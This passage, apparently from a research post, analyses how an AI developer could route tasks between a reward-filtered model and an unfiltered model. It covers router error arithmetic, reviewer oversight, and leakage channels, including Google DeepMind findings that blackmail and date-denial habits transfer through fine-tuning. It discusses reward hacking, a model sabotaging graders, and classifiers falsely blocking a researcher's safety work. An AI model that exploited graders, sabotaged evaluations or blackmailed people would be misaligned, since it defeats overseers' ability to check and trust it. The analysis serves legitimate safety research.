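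Kyle O'Brien, whose safety research at Geodesic involves pretraining models, has described running into the restriction. Fable ran and monitored his training jobs without trouble, but the safeguards flagged ambitious work on making the infrastructure faster, especially analysis of records showing how processors spend their time. He did not yet know how much the switch to Opus would set back his work, but said it was the first time such a restriction might materially affect his research. This is one user's experience, so it can't show how often the safeguards flag safety research. Anthropic (2026) gives a more favourable account, listing frontier model development among the categories with its lowest rates of false alarms as of September 2026.

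Both accounts can be true. A processor record looks the same whether its owner studies safety or is building a rival to Claude, so a classifier could identify the task correctly and still block someone Anthropic would like to help. One answer is trusted access, which Anthropic promises to professional biologists in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Their work on subjects such as virology still falls back to Opus 5.

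Fable shows that a company can sort requests between models in a public product. It gives no evidence about filtering, because Fable has the same knowledge as Mythos and would still have it during a safety test. The restriction also covers almost the opposite of the work a filtered version would need to pass on. It targets the infrastructure for training models, which a version without reward-related text should handle well.

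Users' incentives differ too. They complain when a false alarm from Fable's classifier gives them a weaker model, but they have no reason to object when a router wrongly sends their task to the unfiltered version, which is at least as capable. The developer would therefore have to measure these routing errors itself, or more and more of the work could go to the unfiltered version.

### How much skill would a router recover?

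A router is whatever decides which version gets a task. Suppose 10 out of 100 engineering tasks need knowledge of reward, and the filtered version's success rate on those 10 is 30 percentage points lower than the unfiltered version's. Without a router, the filtered version does all 100 tasks and the overall success rate falls by 3 points, as in the earlier estimate for a machine-learning engineer.

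Now add a router that catches 8 of the 10 tasks and wrongly sends 5% of the other 90 to the unfiltered version. The unfiltered version handles 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 tasks. Only 2 of the tasks that need reward knowledge remain with the filtered version, so the overall loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. In general, if $p$ is the share of tasks that need the knowledge, $c$ the share of those that the router catches, $w$ the share of other tasks that it sends wrongly, and $u - f$ the difference in success,

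$$\text{loss} = p(1-c)(u-f), \qquad \text{share sent to the unfiltered version} = pc + (1-p)w$$

The next table uses the same router for all three jobs. The shares of tasks for coding and alignment research are guesses, chosen only to show how the result changes.

| Job | Tasks in 100 that need reward knowledge | Tasks sent to the unfiltered version | Loss without a router | Loss with a router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
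| Coding assistant | 2 | 6.5 | 0.6 points | 0.12 points |
| Machine-learning engineer | 10 | 12.5 | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| Automated alignment researcher | 70 | 57.5 | 21 points | 4.2 points |

Routing makes the most sense for the machine-learning engineer. The coding assistant loses so little that a router may not be worth the trouble, and about three-quarters of the tasks the router sent to the unfiltered version would be false alarms. For the alignment researcher, the router would send most tasks to the unfiltered version anyway, and the remaining loss would still be larger than the engineer's loss with no router, so it would be simpler to give the unfiltered version all of that work.

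A router that sent more tasks to the unfiltered version would recover more of the lost skill. If it sent 95% of the engineer's reward tasks there, and wrongly sent 20% of the rest, the loss would fall by less than half a point, to 0.15 points, but the number of tasks the unfiltered version handled would more than double, from 12.5 to 27.5.

Missed tasks are probably harder than the ones the router catches, although the calculation assumes they aren't. A router is most likely to miss a task when nobody has mentioned a grader, which is also when the filtered version is least likely to detect one. If success on missed tasks fell by 50 points instead of 30, the engineer's loss would be 1 point.

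Routing helps a lot with long projects that depend on a single reward task. If the unfiltered model succeeds 60% of the time and the filtered model 30%, using only the filtered model would halve the number of successful projects. With a router that sends 80% of these tasks to the unfiltered model, the success rate would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, so the company would lose a tenth of its successful projects instead of half.

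An AI company could route work by repository and team instead of using a classifier to examine each request. It already knows which of its code repositories contain graders and which teams build training environments, so it could give those repositories and teams the unfiltered version and use the filtered one for everything else. This rule would miss the teacher's homework program but would catch most planned work on reward. It also wouldn't rely on the filtered version to identify gaps in its own knowledge.

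### Giving the sensitive work to the more knowledgeable version

Under this division, the unfiltered version, which knows more about graders, would write them. The split therefore wouldn't stop a knowledgeable model from building a grader with a weakness that a later model could exploit. The unfiltered version could also carry more than 12.5% of the risk while handling 12.5% of the tasks, since those may be the tasks where a mistake or sabotage matters most.

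One advantage of a split is that the company can concentrate its reviewers on the small part of the work that the unfiltered version does. If people can carefully check 15 tasks in every 100, they could check everything that version does in the engineer's example. In the usual arrangement, a single unfiltered model does all the work, sensitive or not, so reviewers would have to guess which 15 tasks to read. The benefit depends on the quality of the review, and flaws in a grader can be hard for people to spot.

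The unfiltered version might also behave worse because of the text that filtering would have removed. *Selective Generalization* cites the Claude 4 model card as reporting that training on AI safety data degraded alignment. The difference could be small after post-training, as it was in Hu's experiment. Either way, the company would have to test both versions, since good results from the filtered one would be weak evidence about the other. The tests would also be less trustworthy for the unfiltered version, because its training data would include more about how tests work. Applying Tice's narrow filter to both versions would reduce this problem, and neither needs the details of its own safety tests to do its job.

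### How knowledge could pass between the versions

Two versions that work in the same company will share files. The unfiltered version might write a grader, with comments about its weak points, in a repository that the filtered version also uses. Or the filtered version might investigate a crash and open a log showing that every answer containing "408" got full reward. It could then learn that this grader accepts such answers, even without knowing what reward hacking is. Shilov and colleagues expect models that have had parameters removed to pick up information from a prompt just as filtered models do.

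Companies can already limit this kind of sharing by restricting access to files, removing comments from shared code and giving the filtered version a score without the script behind it. But an engineer who can't see the grader will find some bugs much harder to fix, so tight restrictions would bring back part of the loss the split was meant to avoid. The filtered version normally doesn't retain what it reads after a task ends, but *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a comment on the GRAM work, discusses future models that keep learning on the job or work out the missing knowledge themselves. The split might last only a few weeks for those models.

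Training the filtered version on the unfiltered version's answers is a less obvious channel between them. A company might do this because those answers would be convenient examples for supervised fine-tuning. It could delete every answer that mentions reward and assume that nothing else would pass to the filtered version. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

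Google DeepMind studied habits that its Gemini models picked up during fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived test scenario and denying that the year is 2026. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. Flash acquired both habits when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's own training data. Since the prompts were the same, the habits must have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

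They then looked for the answers responsible. The confusion about dates disappeared when they replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's for 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The researchers don't know how the habits persisted after the prompts were deleted. Milder examples elsewhere in the data may have been enough to teach them, or the model may have inferred what kind of assistant would give the remaining answers.

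These results are preliminary and concern habits rather than technical knowledge. A filtered model is unlikely to learn the Bradley–Terry formula from answers about cooking, but it might more plausibly pick up a tendency to think about how someone will score its work, which the filter was partly meant to reduce. A third habit, expressing negative emotion when users repeatedly call the model wrong, depended much less on which model wrote the answers, so not every habit transfers.

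Traits could pass more easily between two versions of the same model than between the Gemini models. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from answers unrelated to that trait, provided both models started from the same weights. Google DeepMind considers this an unlikely explanation for its results because Flash and Pro started from different weights. A filtered model and its late branch would meet the condition. Nobody appears to have tested whether knowledge or habits related to reward pass between them in this way.

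The safest policy would be never to train the filtered version on the unfiltered version's answers. The company could instead get answers from people, or from an unrelated model without the habits it wants to avoid. In Google DeepMind's experiments, replacing the teacher model worked where deleting examples failed. The answers might be worse if the replacement is a weaker model, and the company would have to keep track of which version wrote what, which gets difficult once both have edited the same files for months.
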